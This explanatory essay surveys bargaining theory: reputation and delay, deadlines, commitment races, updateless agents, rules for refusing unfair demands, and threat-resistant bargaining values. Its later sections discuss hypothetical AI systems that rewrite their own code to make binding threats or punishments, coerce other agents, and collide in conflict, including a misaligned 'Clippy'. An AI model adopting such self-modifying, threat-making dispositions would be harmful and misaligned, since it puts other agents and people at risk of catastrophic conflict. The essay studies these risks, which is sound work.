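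Optimism can also cause delay without committed types. In *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, the players know their present bargaining power but may be too optimistic about how future events will change it. Political parties may reach gridlock before an election because each hopes to have more bargaining power afterwards.

An agent might not trust any equilibrium prediction about its opponent. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a 2012 paper in which Wolitzky asked what a player could guarantee itself if it assumed only that an uncommitted opponent would respond rationally to some belief. The player announces a path of demands and becomes committed to it with probability *z*. It can guarantee itself a share of 1/(1 − ln *z*), which is 30 percent when *z* is 0.10 and 18 percent when *z* is 0.01. It does this by first demanding that share and then raising its demand at its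 discount rate, so that the other side bears the loss from delay. The guaranteed share is far less than an agent gets when its opponent gives in at once, but it does not depend on the opponent having the right beliefs.

### Almost knowing the other side's position

*Bargaining under Almost Complete Information* (Basak, 2022) shows that delay caused by hidden facts can vanish or persist when the agents are almost certain about those facts, depending on what one holds fixed. Two political leaders bargain over a trade bill while public opinion leans towards one of them. If a leader with the public on her side compromises too far, her voters punish her and she gets nothing. If both leaders know which way opinion leans, the other leader immediately offers her just enough to satisfy those voters.

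Suppose there is a small chance that a leader does not know which way public opinion leans. Her opponent can then exaggerate how angry his own voters would be about a compromise. A war of attrition follows, in which leaders who know that opinion is against them give in before leaders who do not know which way it leans. In the first phase, one leader may keep bluffing even though she knows the public favours her opponent.

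As the chance of ignorance shrinks to zero with everything else fixed, the leaders almost always agree at once on the terms they would reach with full information. But Basak finds that for any given chance of ignorance, even 0.1 percent, a quick deal is not guaranteed. If one side's voters are intolerant enough of compromise, one of the two leaders never gives in at the start, even when she knows that opinion is against her.

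### Deadlines and changing payoffs

The rate of giving in stays constant at *r*/2 only if what an agent loses by waiting also stays constant, and a deadline changes that loss. Suppose the talks will collapse at an unknown moment between periods 19 and 20, with every moment equally likely. An agent that holds out during that time risks losing its payoff of 1 altogether, as well as the interest on it. The other side must then give in at a rate equal to half the sum of the discount rate and the current risk of collapse. With *r* = 0.1, this rate is 0.05 until period 19, when it jumps to 0.55. It is above 5 when a tenth of a period is left.

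In *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines*, Fanning (2016) offers this as a reason so many deals come just before a deadline. In his model, agreements cluster at the start and near the end, with few in between, and some negotiations fail. His *Supplement to “Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines”* (2016) extends the results to a deadline that everyone knows, if the time needed to carry out a deal is uncertain. For example, two football clubs may agree on a transfer before a midnight deadline but fail to finish the paperwork in time.

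The deadline can also remove the advantage of being patient. When committed types have fixed demands and are very rare, the outcome in Fanning's model approaches the Nash bargaining solution, regardless of how impatient either side is. This happens because a standoff would last until close to the deadline, when the risk of losing everything is much larger than the cost of waiting. Fanning found that if committed types can follow more complicated strategies, the outcome approaches a different division.

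*Bargaining with Deadlines* (Sandholm and Vulkan, 1999) models two agents that each know their own deadline but not the other's. An agent that offers to share the gains reveals that its deadline is probably early, so the other does better by refusing and waiting. If the other accepts, the agent that made the offer learns that it could have won by waiting. Rational agents therefore never agree on a real compromise, and in most cases their patience and attitude to risk make no difference.

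Payoffs can also change at random during a standoff, as when two firms in an unstable market each hope that the other will leave. Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti (2022), in *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty*, showed that if the firms differ, they cannot both give in at smoothly varying rates. In the paper's mixed equilibria, firms instead leave when market conditions reach particular levels. The standoff can still happen, but with long quiet periods interrupted by moments when one firm is suddenly likely to quit.

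### One reputation in two disputes

An agent with a reputation for holding out may need it in more than one dispute. Suppose A has the same 3/1 dispute with two firms, B and C, and everyone can see who gives in to whom. A's committed type never gives in to either firm. The probabilities of being committed are 0.16 for B, 0.02 for A and 0.01 for C. With the formulas in Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026), in *Reputational Spillovers*, the ordinary agents expect these payoffs:

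| | If the disputes are separate and private | If everyone sees both disputes |
|---|---|---|
| A, from both disputes together | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2.75 | 2.28 |
| C | 1 | 2 |

If the disputes were separate, C would probably hesitate to resist A, since A is twice as likely to be committed, and C would give in at the start half the time. When both disputes are public, A instead gives in to both firms at the start half the time. Once A has accepted one firm's option, the other firm knows that A is ordinary, so A has to accept that firm's option too.

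B is so likely to be committed that it can begin by waiting. While A holds out, it forgoes interest on two deals, and at first only C might give in. C must therefore give in at twice the usual rate to keep A willing to wait, which makes C's reputation grow twice as fast. By the time C's reputation equals B's, A's must be equally strong. A's reputation starts too low to catch up in time unless A sometimes gives in at the very start.

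Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser proved that sharing a reputation in this way never benefits A, the agent in the middle. It makes no difference if A is at least as likely to be committed as both B and C, but it hurts A if A's probability of being committed lies between theirs. This loss remains even if all three probabilities shrink towards zero in proportion. C gains more when A's dispute with B is larger. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser suggest that, for this reason, small holdout creditors may get good terms from a government that has a more important negotiation with other creditors at the same time.

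## The race to commit first

In the reputation models, an agent can win because there is a small chance that it cannot back down. An agent can also deliberately make itself unable to back down. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) bases its account of bargaining on this tactic, which Schelling called "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice".

In his main example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The seller would accept $16,000 rather than lose the sale, but knows that the buyer would go higher, so announcing a limit achieves little. Instead, the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price is above $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000, more than the house is worth, so the seller can only take $16,000 or keep the house.

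Schelling noticed that if the seller can reach the third party, the seller can offer them a small sum to release the buyer and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. The bet then only shifts the bargaining to the third party. Bets with many different people would be harder to undo.

Negotiators have other ways to make it hard or impossible for themselves to concede. Union officials may convince their members that the firm can afford to pay $2. The officials would then lose their posts if they accepted $1.60. A government may negotiate under a law that limits what it can concede, when its legislature will not meet in time to change that law.

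Schelling then imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If each side knows what the deal is worth to the other, the first to attach those words to an offer wins, because the other can only accept or go without. But suppose the two sides bargain by letter, and a letter binds its writer as soon as it is signed. Both may sign before either letter arrives, and then there is no sale. A bargainer who is known not to receive letters has an advantage here, because no letter can deter them and the other side has to hold back.

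### Commit or wait

We can add the letter writers' problem to the 3/1 game. Each agent first chooses whether to commit to its own option or wait, without seeing what the other chooses. If only one commits, it gets 3, and the other gives in and gets 1. If both commit, each gets 0. If both wait, they toss a fair coin, and each gets 2 on average.

| | B commits | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A commits** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
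| **A waits** | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

This is a game of chicken. If A thinks B will commit with probability *p*, A expects 3(1 − *p*) from committing and *p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − *p* from waiting. Committing is better when *p* is below 1/2.

Suppose each agent puts the other's chance of committing at 0.3. Each expects 2.1 from committing and 1.7 from waiting, so both commit and both get 0, though each made the better choice given its belief. In the mixed equilibrium, where their beliefs are accurate, each agent commits half the time. Both therefore commit a quarter of the time, and each expects 1.5, which is still less than the 2 each would get if both waited.

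The threshold of 1/2 depends on the agents tossing a coin if both wait. If they would fight a war of attrition instead, each would expect a payoff of only 1 from waiting, and committing would be better whenever *p* was below 2/3. Agents that bargain badly therefore have more reason to commit before bargaining starts.

If the agents can commit at any time, bargaining becomes a commitment race. An agent that sees the other has already committed will give in, so each wants to commit before it can see what the other has done.

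### Commitments that can fail

The commit-or-wait game assumes that commitments always hold. Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, studied commitments that may not hold. In his model, two bargainers make demands at the same time. If the demands clash, each bargainer privately learns how much they would lose by backing down, then decides whether to do so.

In *Bargaining with uncertain commitment*, Dutta (2011) reproduces Crawford's main result in a simpler setting. Backing down costs either nothing or more than the whole pie is worth, and each side has probability *q* of facing the high cost, which leaves it stuck with its commitment. If *q* is below 1/2, every equilibrium carries some risk of no deal.

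It may seem odd that disagreement is unavoidable when commitments are weak. The reason is that a slightly greedy demand is then a cheap gamble. Suppose the pie is worth 1, each side plans to demand half, and *q* is 0.2. If A raises its demand to 0.6, it can expect the following:

| | Probability | A gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both are stuck | 0.04 | 0 |
| Only A is stuck | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Only B is stuck | 0.16 | 0.50 |
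| Neither is stuck, and both back down | 0.64 | 0.55 |

In the last case, each side takes what the other offered and they share the rest. A's average payoff is 0.528, more than the 0.5 from an even split, so an even split is not an equilibrium. In one equilibrium, both sides demand 0.6, the talks fail 4 percent of the time, and each side's expected payoff is 0.48.

When *q* is above 1/2, the gain from a small increase in A's demand no longer makes up for the risk that both sides are stuck. A large increase would leave B so little that B would hold firm even if it could back down without penalty. Equilibria without conflict are then possible, although others with conflict remain. A similar pattern appears with more than two players. Miettinen and Vanberg, in *Commitment and conflict in multilateral bargaining*, found that when agreement must be unanimous, every equilibrium is inefficient if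 commitments are likely enough to fail.

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) found that disagreement can be very likely even when commitments never fail, if making one has a small cost. Suppose two people have 4 in cash to divide. Each may pay 0.1 to make an irrevocable demand, and if neither does, they split the money evenly. A lone committer demands all 4, so a person who waits gets nothing unless the other also waits. In two equilibria, one person commits and takes everything. In the only symmetric equilibrium, each commits with probability 0.95, and they fail to agree 90 percent of the time. Lowering the cost of commitment makes disagreement even more likely.

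In a 2008 version of their model, commitments can fail at random. Suppose attempting to commit is free and succeeds with probability *q*, and an agent whose attempt fails is free to give in or negotiate. If B attempts to commit, A can expect:

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | A expects if it also attempts | A expects if it waits | Chance of no deal if both attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.98 | 1.80 | 0.01 |
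| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.81 |

If B attempts commitment, A does better in every row by attempting too, because B's attempt might fail and A's might succeed. Attempting is also better if B waits. Both sides therefore attempt, as in a prisoner's dilemma, although each would get 2 if both waited. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* notes that this result applies when the sides can attempt commitment only before negotiations and cannot be certain of success.

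Dutta objects that in this model, a failed attempt to commit forces an agent to back down whatever the other side does, so if both attempts fail, both agents back down. But an agent that was not forced to back down would rather hold firm if it expected the other to give in.

In Dutta's own version, the cost of backing down can be anything from zero to more than the pie is worth. After a clash, both sides learn both costs almost exactly. A greedy demand then has a further disadvantage, because the other side has less to gain by giving in and is more likely to hold firm. This is enough to rule out disagreement in equilibrium if both sides face the same unknown cost, or if their costs are independent and tend to be high. Disagreement returns if the only possible costs are zero and prohibitive, because a side's decision to back down then need not depend on how much the other demands.

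### Commitments that do not last

Incompatible commitments do less damage if the two sides can try again. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments wear off at random, and a bargainer whose commitment has lapsed can make a new one. The two sides begin with incompatible commitments and agree when one of these lapses, so agreement is delayed rather than permanently prevented. The faster commitments wear off, the more equal the final terms are.

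*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) considers commitments that last only one round. Both sides announce demands. If the demands clash, each side either sticks to its own or accepts what the other has offered, and accepting carries a penalty of *k* times the amount it gives up. If both stick, they make new demands in the next round, where there is no penalty for demanding less. A politician, for example, may lose more support by openly accepting an opponent's terms than by returning later with a softer position.

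Dutta first assumes that the two sides know each other well enough to avoid any plan that is worse for both than one they would use later in the talks. Under this assumption, they agree at once. If they are equally patient and *k* is 1 for both, each side can get anything from a third to two-thirds of the pie. If *k* is 10 for both, the range narrows to between 47.6 and 52.4 percent. If *k* is 20 for A and 10 for B, A gets about two-thirds. This supports Schelling's claim that a bargainer does better when it would lose more by retreating.

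Strangers might not coordinate so well. If each side's behaviour depends only on the round and the current demands, they may make extreme demands for several rounds just because each expects the other to. This delay is limited, and with a discount factor of 0.9 it can last at most three rounds when *k* is 1 for both sides and at most 17 when *k* is 10. If conceding were impossible, the two sides could keep demanding everything forever.

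Attempts to commit therefore lead to conflict in some economic models but not in others. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, summarise earlier work showing that when the sides can back down and everyone knows what they would lose by doing so, commitment typically changes who gets what without wasting anything. Disagreement is more likely when the sides commit without seeing each other's commitments, when they do not know how binding those commitments will be, and when they cannot try again.

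### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that advanced AI systems could face these conditions in an extreme form. He begins with agents he calls consequentialists, which choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and do not care whether someone created their present options through malice. He describes them as both bullies and cowards. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in without retaliating, and it will give in to credible threats unless it is worried enough about its reputation.

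When two such agents meet, the one that commits first can largely control the other, so each wants to commit as early as possible. But an agent that commits early has had less time to think and knows less about the world. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing, which makes the pot grow, or ending the game by taking the larger share. Both do well if they keep passing, but each wants to end the game just before the other does. Similarly, the agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing sooner.

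Agents that commit without knowing about each other may make incompatible commitments. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and rewrite themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. Many years later they meet, and their commitments force them into all-out war.

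Two sides can end up fighting even if their standards differ only slightly. In the earlier example of dividing 10 in cash with a risk-averse B, Nash's solution gave B 3.33. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives each side the same fraction of the highest utility it could get, which works out to 3.82 for B. If A has bound itself to Nash's standard and B to the other, they will fight over 0.49. If they had chosen the opposite standards, their demands would have been compatible, with 0.49 left over.

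Kokotajlo argues that even an advanced AI might not see this danger in time to make a better commitment. The agents know that delay puts them at a disadvantage, so they may commit before they are wise enough to recognize the danger. They may also make mistakes that nobody has anticipated.

He also considers the objection that people rarely carry out costly threats. An AI could alter its own code to make more drastic commitments than people can, and others might find these commitments easier to believe. Some AI systems might be hard to retaliate against, or might not expect to meet others who would punish them for showing weakness. People do sometimes fight disastrous wars, especially where no authority can stop them.

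Another objection is that an AI that falls for an argument to act before it is too late would fall for many others, and so would be too foolish to be dangerous. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but does not want to rely on it. He is not certain that commitment races are a serious problem. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he says he is now glad he had no way to bind himself.

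His argument depends heavily on how many agents would give in to a commitment. Suppose A expects nobody else to commit, but thinks that a fraction *f* of other agents would refuse to yield if A committed. A expects a payoff of 3(1 − *f*) from committing and 2 from waiting, so waiting is better if *f* is above 1/3. Yudkowsky thinks agents should refuse unfair demands often enough to make such demands unprofitable, and concludes that only foolish agents would race. But an agent that has already committed, expecting others to yield, may still end up in conflict with one that refuses.

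### Being first without moving first

In a commitment race, "first" refers to logical time, the order in which the agents work out facts about each other's decisions, rather than clock time. Kokotajlo explains that each agent learns about the others along its own subjective timeline, and at each point it gives way to the commitments it has learned about so far. Suppose A is built decades before B but predicts B's policy before settling on its own. If B settles on its policy without considering A's, B has effectively committed first.

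A can therefore lose by learning about B. Suppose again that A puts the chance that B will commit at 0.3, and that A can read B's program before choosing. Reading helps A if B does not know about it. A yields and gets 1 if it finds that B has committed, and otherwise commits and gets 3. Its average payoff is 2.4, compared with 2.1 from committing without looking.

But if B knows that A will read its program and respond in this way, B will commit for certain, and A will get 1. The harm comes from B's expectation that A will read it. A would do better if it could show that it had not read the program and would not, like Schelling's bargainer who cannot receive letters.

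The better predictor can thus end up with the worse deal. If B is a simple program that always insists and cannot model A, A may work this out immediately and yield. Schelling similarly noted that a threat of mutual destruction does not deter a human opponent who cannot understand it.

If two agents each try to predict the other by simulating its full reasoning, neither will finish, because each simulation contains the other. At least one must stop and act on a guess. If one agent stops early and insists on its terms, the other may end up predicting that decision, so the agents can also race to stop thinking first.

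A responder can gain the same advantage even though it acts last. In the game that Chlaß and Miettinen study, a proposer offers a division of 12 euros and a responder accepts or refuses. If there is no deal, the proposer gets 2 and the responder gets nothing. With purely selfish players, the proposer can keep all 12. But if the responder can first announce a binding minimum, it can ask for 10. The proposer will then offer 10, because it cannot get more than the 2 this leaves it. The responder would not need to announce anything if the proposer could reliably predict that the responder would refuse less than 10.

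The proposer gains nothing by committing at the same time as the responder. If it waits, it can see the responder's minimum and offer exactly that. Committing to keep more than 2 risks a clash and cannot get the proposer more than waiting would. So only the responder has a reason to race. In the commit-or-wait game, both agents have a reason to race because neither will get to make a final offer.

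### Would updateless agents race?

An agent that wants others to predict its refusals has a reason to become updateless. Kokotajlo compares this to making many commitments at once, and he expects consequentialist agents to want to do it as soon as possible. But no real agent can work out every consequence of what it knows, so it must decide how long to think about game theory and what other programs will do before becoming updateless.

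According to DiGiovanni, others believe that updateless agents have no need to race. In their view, an agent can be "open-mindedly" updateless, which means that it does what a wiser version of its past self would have wanted to commit to. Since it can always act as if it had committed earlier, it can keep learning and thinking, as long as it does not act on information that would weaken its bargaining position.

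DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent some of the mistakes Kokotajlo worries about, if agents could reason this way when they bargain and prove to others that they do. He considers these big assumptions. If one AI had bound itself to Nash's solution only because it had never thought of any other, a wiser version of its past self might have accepted either standard.

But two updateless agents may understand every bargaining solution and still want different outcomes. They then face the simultaneous game of chicken that DiGiovanni describes again. In the commit-or-wait game, two updateless agents that each start with a belief of 0.3 will both adopt a policy of insisting and stick to it when they discover the clash. An ordinary agent that had not yet committed would yield at that point and get 1, but each of these agents gets 0.

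The outcome therefore depends on the agents' priors, which are the beliefs they hold before they learn about each other. If both thought the other had a 0.6 chance of insisting, both would wait and expect 2. If A put that chance at 0.3 and B put it at 0.6, A would insist and B would yield. Martín Soto stressed the role of priors in a 2024 post, *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. Two agents can be equally updateless and still have different priors, so they may adopt policies that clash. An agent could avoid this by revising its policy when it learns more, but that would make it less updateless, and others could again gain by committing first.

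The case against racing is stronger if the agents' decisions are linked. In the commit-or-wait game, exact twins that take their link into account will both wait, because each gets 2 if both wait and 0 if both commit. A modest chance of facing a twin can be enough to make waiting the better choice. Suppose A thinks that B is a twin with probability *t*, and that otherwise B commits with probability 0.3. A expects 2.1(1 − *t*) from committing and 2*t* + 1.7(1 − *t*) from waiting, so it should wait if *t* is above 1/6. If A is instead sure that B would wait when it is not a twin, A should wait only if *t* is above 1/3.

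DiGiovanni doubts that agents will be linked closely enough for this to work reliably. Two agents may follow the same decision theory but describe the situation differently, notice different evidence or use different calculation shortcuts. Agents that have dealt with different opponents may also have learned to bargain differently. And an agent that expects others to give in has a reason to make its decision independent of theirs. He still thinks capable agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, partly because more agents will accept a fair demand than an extreme one. But he thinks the arguments that they are certain to do so are overconfident.

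Wei Dai, whose work in 2009 began the updateless approach, is not sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He has thought about commitment races on and off since then without making much progress. In his view, Yudkowsky has described what he would do in one game, but nobody has shown how to turn that into a general decision theory. The best available answer may be for each agent to race as cleverly as it can, or to combine racing with trade and cooperation. Kokotajlo has suggested that there may be no simple decision rule that works well among many different agents that can learn about each other and modify themselves. In April 2025, a post titled *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, claimed to have found a solution, but the post later reported a flaw in that solution.

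## Refusing an unfair demand

Yudkowsky has said what he would do in only one game, the ultimatum game. One agent demands part of a sum, say $10, and the other, the responder, either accepts the rest or refuses, which leaves both with nothing. Subgame perfection requires the responder to accept anything above zero. Arbital's *Ultimatum Game* explains that causal and evential agents would accept even $1. Agents that follow logical decision theory, a family of views that includes Yudkowsky and Soares's, also consider that a proposer who expects them to refuse $1 has a reason to offer more.

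Refusing every unfair demand is wasteful when the two sides honestly disagree about what is fair. If A thinks 5 each is fair and B sincerely thinks it deserves 6, A gets nothing by refusing to take less than 5, though it could have had 4. Yudkowsky proposes that A sometimes accept, but refuse just often enough that B gains nothing by demanding more than A thinks is fair.

### How often to refuse

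If A accepts a demand of 6 with probability *p*, B expects 6*p*. This equals 5, the amount A thinks is fair, when *p* is 5/6. A therefore accepts with a probability just below 5/6, so that B expects slightly less than 5. A itself expects 5/6 × 4 = 3.33. For larger demands, ignoring the slight reduction, the numbers are:

| B demands | A accepts with probability | B expects | A expects |
|---|---|---|---|
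| 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 5 | 3.33 |
| 7 | 0.71 | 5 | 2.14 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 0.56 | 5 | 0.56 |

A bears almost all of the loss. When B demands 6, A expects to get 1.67 less than its fair share and 0.67 less than it would get by accepting.

In general, let *x* be B's demand, *F* the amount A thinks is fair for B, and *d* what B gets if there is no deal. A accepts with a probability just below

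(*F* − *d*) / (*x* − *d*).

Suppose a fair deal gives each side 12, no deal gives each 8, and B demands a deal that gives B 13 and A 11. Under the formula, A accepts with probability 4/5, so B gets 12 on average and A gets 10.4. Because the formula uses only B's payoffs, it also covers unfair deals that shrink the total. In an example from Tom Shlomi, a fair trade would give each side $10, but one trader insists on a trade that gives it $15 and the other $4. The formula then gives an acceptance probability of 2/3.

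The slight reduction matters because at exactly 5/6, B would be indifferent between demanding 5 and 6. *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims*, which applies the ultimatum game to a voting bloc and a candidate, subtracts a small amount from 5/6 for a demand of 6 and twice that amount from 5/7 for a demand of 7. If the small amount is 0.01, B expects 5 from a fair demand, 4.94 from demanding 6 and 4.86 from demanding 7, so each increase lowers B's expected payoff.

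The same rule applies to the plug dispute. If A and B think a fair coin toss is the right way to settle it, each should expect a payoff of 2. If B has already committed to its own plug, A should yield with a probability just below 2/3, which leaves B with slightly less than 2 and A with about 0.67. Refusing a third of the time deters B as much as a population in which a third of agents always refuse. If both agents follow this rule and know that they both do, neither has a reason to commit first.

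A must choose its policy before B makes a demand, and B must know the policy. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes the responder as having "locked in" a curve that gives its probability of accepting each split. The aim is to ensure that neither side gains by distorting its own estimate of what is fair, not to retaliate. Once B has demanded 6, though, A would do better to accept for certain. An agent that uses ordinary causal decision theory could therefore follow the policy only if it had bound itself beforehand.

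### Demanders that never adjust

Some agents would make the same demand whatever A's policy was, such as a B that commits even when it foresees a refusal. *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* compares these agents to stones. A should accept a demand of 6 from an agent that it knows to be of this kind.

B might have made itself unable to change its demand because it expected A to give in to agents that can't back down. If so, A's policy helped create the demand, and A has a reason to refuse. A therefore needs to know whether B can change its demand and, if not, why, but it may be unable to find out.

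Suppose a fraction *s* of demanders always demand 6, the rest demand whatever whole number gets them the most on average, and A cannot tell which kind it faces. A can still compare policies. If A accepts everything that leaves it at least 1, the flexible demanders demand 9, and A gets (1 − *s*) + 4*s* on average. If A follows Yudkowsky's rule, the flexible demanders demand 5, and A gets 5(1 − *s*) + 3.33*s* on average. A does better with the rule unless more than six in seven demanders always demand 6. This comparison assumes that every flexible demander knows A's policy.

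### Does the other side have to adapt?

DiGiovanni argues that the rule can be relied on to prevent conflict only if nearly all capable agents adopt it and coordinate on the same standard of fairness, or if the other side reliably chooses the best response to one's own policy. He finds neither assumption plausible. An agent that follows the rule does not let the other side's demands change its standard, and the other side may hold to a high demand for the same reason.

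Soto objects that B can also try to change A's standard of fairness, by punishing it just as A's rule punishes B's. Suppose B thinks that 6 is its fair share. It demands 6 from agents that would always accept 6, but 9 from agents that would sometimes refuse 6. Under the schedule with reductions of 0.01 per step, if A keeps its standard, it accepts the demand of 9 about 52 percent of the time and expects 0.52. If A adopts B's standard, it gets 4. B expects 4.64 if A holds firm and gets 6 if A gives way, so B expects more than it would get by demanding 5 if it thinks A will give way more than about 26 percent of the time.

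Yudkowsky replied that he expects capable agents to act so that neither side gains by trying to outthink the other, rather than treat bargaining as a contest that the more sophisticated agent wins. If an opponent kept trying anyway, he would refuse its terms no matter how sophisticated it was.

Soto agreed that a superintelligence could behave like this, but asked why most would. He argued that never rewarding such escalation is itself a standard of fairness, which other agents may not share. An AI that starts out believing that most others will predict it and give in has a reason to be stubborn. If it then meets another like itself, both do badly, and the other's loss does not make up for its own. Yudkowsky's reply explains how an agent can avoid rewarding escalation, but does not show that other agents will anticipate this before they commit.

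### Being harmed without being exploited

Kokotajlo separates two things that an agent might want from a policy of refusal, protection from exploitation and protection from harm. An agent is exploited only if the exploiter benefits. Nobody can exploit a rock, or use threats to exploit an agent that never gives in to them. But others can still harm such an agent if they have already committed to do so or do not mind ending up worse off themselves.

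Suppose that B will punish a refusal, without losing anything itself, in a way that leaves A with −20 instead of 0. If A accepts a demand of 6 with probability 5/6, B still expects only 5. The times A accepts add 3.33 to its expected payoff and the times it refuses subtract 3.33, so A expects 0. A's refusals keep B from profiting from the unfair demand, but A would get 4 by always giving in.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar case in 1984. Two people share an island, and one enslaves the other by threatening to set off a bomb that would kill them both. The slave escapes by becoming someone who visibly ignores all threats, which makes threatening him pointless. Later the bomb's owner forgets this and demands a coconut. The former slave refuses, and both die. Parfit thought it had been rational to acquire the disposition but irrational to act on it at that moment. Defenders of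 logical decision theory would reject this separation, because they judge an act by the policy that produces it.

DiGiovanni accepted Kokotajlo's distinction but thought its first half was trivially true, since an agent that never concedes to bullies is never exploited by them. The hard part is refusing to concede without losing too much as a result. He added that an agent that carries out a punishment that also harms itself need not be stupid, since its commitment may have been a good choice when it was made.

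Kokotajlo is still fairly optimistic. If many agents have defences against exploitation, a bully will waste resources, get into fights and perhaps provoke others to unite against it. He expects most agents to have such defences, because evolution, culture or training will have shaped them, and few will start out caring only about consequences. One defence he suggests is a constraint against any action that the agent's classifier labels as giving in to exploitation. How well this works depends on whether opponents can find demands that the classifier misses and how many good deals it wrongly rejects.

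### Stepped concessions

Refusing at random risks losing a worthwhile deal completely. Yudkowsky had earlier suggested a way to avoid this in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. An agent may accept a deal it considers unfair to itself, but only if the other side also does worse than it would under the fair deal.

A lists the outcomes it will accept, starting with the one it thinks is fair. In Yudkowsky's example, the list begins (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), with A's payoff first. Each outcome is worse for both agents than the one before it, and less fair to A. B makes a similar list, starting from its own idea of fairness, and they settle on an outcome that is on both lists. If the outcomes become too lopsided before the lists overlap, the agents make no deal.

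Suppose the total is 200 and B thinks that (94, 106) is fair. B's list continues (93, 104), (92, 102) and so on, with B giving up two units for each one that A loses. The lists meet at (88, 94), six steps down each. If B had made a larger or smaller opening claim and conceded at the same rate, the results would have been:

| B's opening claim | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 103 | 94 | 97 |
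| 106 | 88 | 94 |
| 112 | 76 | 88 |

B cannot gain by claiming more, because any deal must be on A's list, and no deal on that list gives B more than 100. A larger claim only moves the deal further down the list. B's list limits A in the same way. Each agent considers the deal at (88, 94) unfair to itself, but can see that the other has not profited from disagreeing.

Stuart Armstrong proposed a less wasteful variant in which each side gets what the other thinks it deserves. Here A would get 94 and B would get 100, which is better for both than (88, 94). But B would get 100 whatever it claimed for itself, so it could raise its claim to reduce A's payoff out of spite, or threaten to. Yudkowsky's steps give B a reason not to do this, even if each step lowers B's payoff only slightly. Another commenter pointed out that the result approaches Armstrong's as the amount the other side loses at each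 step shrinks towards zero.

*Cooperative Oracles* formalizes Yudkowsky's idea by giving each player a "fair set", the outcomes in which it does not feel exploited. Neither this model nor the original proposal determines what is fair. Yudkowsky assumes that each agent can identify a fair outcome and asks how it should treat agents that disagree.

An agent may also prefer not to use the procedure. DiGiovanni imagines an aligned AI called Friendly and a misaligned one called Clippy. Clippy is confident that Friendly would back down if the only alternative were a fight. It therefore refuses stepped concessions, because they would give Friendly less to fear from a clash and Friendly might then demand more.

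Suppose Clippy demands 120 out of 200 and Friendly considers 100 fair. If Friendly backs down, Clippy gets 120. If Friendly refuses, they fight and both get nothing, unless they use stepped concessions, which give Clippy 80 and Friendly 60. Without stepped concessions, Clippy thinks Friendly will back down 90 percent of the time, so it expects 108. With them, Clippy would expect 116 if the chance of Friendly backing down stayed at 90 percent, but only 100 if the chance fell to 50 percent. Clippy should take part in stepped concessions only if it thinks the chance would stay above 70 percent.

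Friendly could promise not to demand more if Clippy takes part than it would if Clippy declined. But to check this promise, Clippy would have to know what Friendly would have demanded in the other case, which is harder to verify than most commitments. Clippy's willingness to take part also depends on what Friendly would infer from its decision.

### Bargaining values that resist threats

The rules for refusing demands start from a fair outcome, and some methods of choosing that outcome reward threats. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* discusses the CoCo (cooperative-competitive) value, which applies when players can pay each other. The players choose whatever produces the largest total payoff, then divide it according to how they would do in a contest where each tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's.

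If the payoffs in the 3/1 game are in money, the largest total is 4 and the contest is a tie, so each agent gets 2. Suppose A has a button that takes 10 from B and costs A nothing. A then wins the contest by 10 and is entitled to half of this on top of its 2, so A gets 7 and B gets −3, although nobody presses the button. If the button took 20, A would get 12, so each agent has a reason to build the most harmful device it can.

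In 2022, a writer who uses the name Diffractor proposed the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value as an alternative. One player, picked at random, moves first and is assumed to face an opponent that maximises its own payoff. In the 3/1 game, if A goes first, it commits to its own option. B could then get 1 by matching, so A must leave B that 1 and can take the other 3. If B goes first, the payoffs are reversed. Each agent's ROSE value is its average payoff over the two equally likely orders, which is 2.

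The button does not change this result. If A presses it, B's best payoff and the total that A can extract from both fall by 10, and A still gets 3. Diffractor proved that such unconditional threats never affect the ROSE value and that it gives each player at least what that player could guarantee for itself. In the simplest case, where one player chooses an action and the other can only pay, the ROSE value is the only one that satisfies these two conditions and three other plausible ones.

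Threats that depend on the other side's response can still benefit the agent that makes them. Suppose B chooses between X, which gives A 2 and B 8, and Y, which gives A 8 and B 1. The ROSE value is 2 for A and 8 for B. If A gains a device that destroys B's payoff of 8 only when B chooses X, A can get 8 by moving first, and the ROSE value becomes 5 each. Making the device a hundred times more destructive would not help A more. Under the ROSE value, the gain from a threat depends on what the threatener could extract with it, while under the CoCo value the gain grows with the harm threatened.

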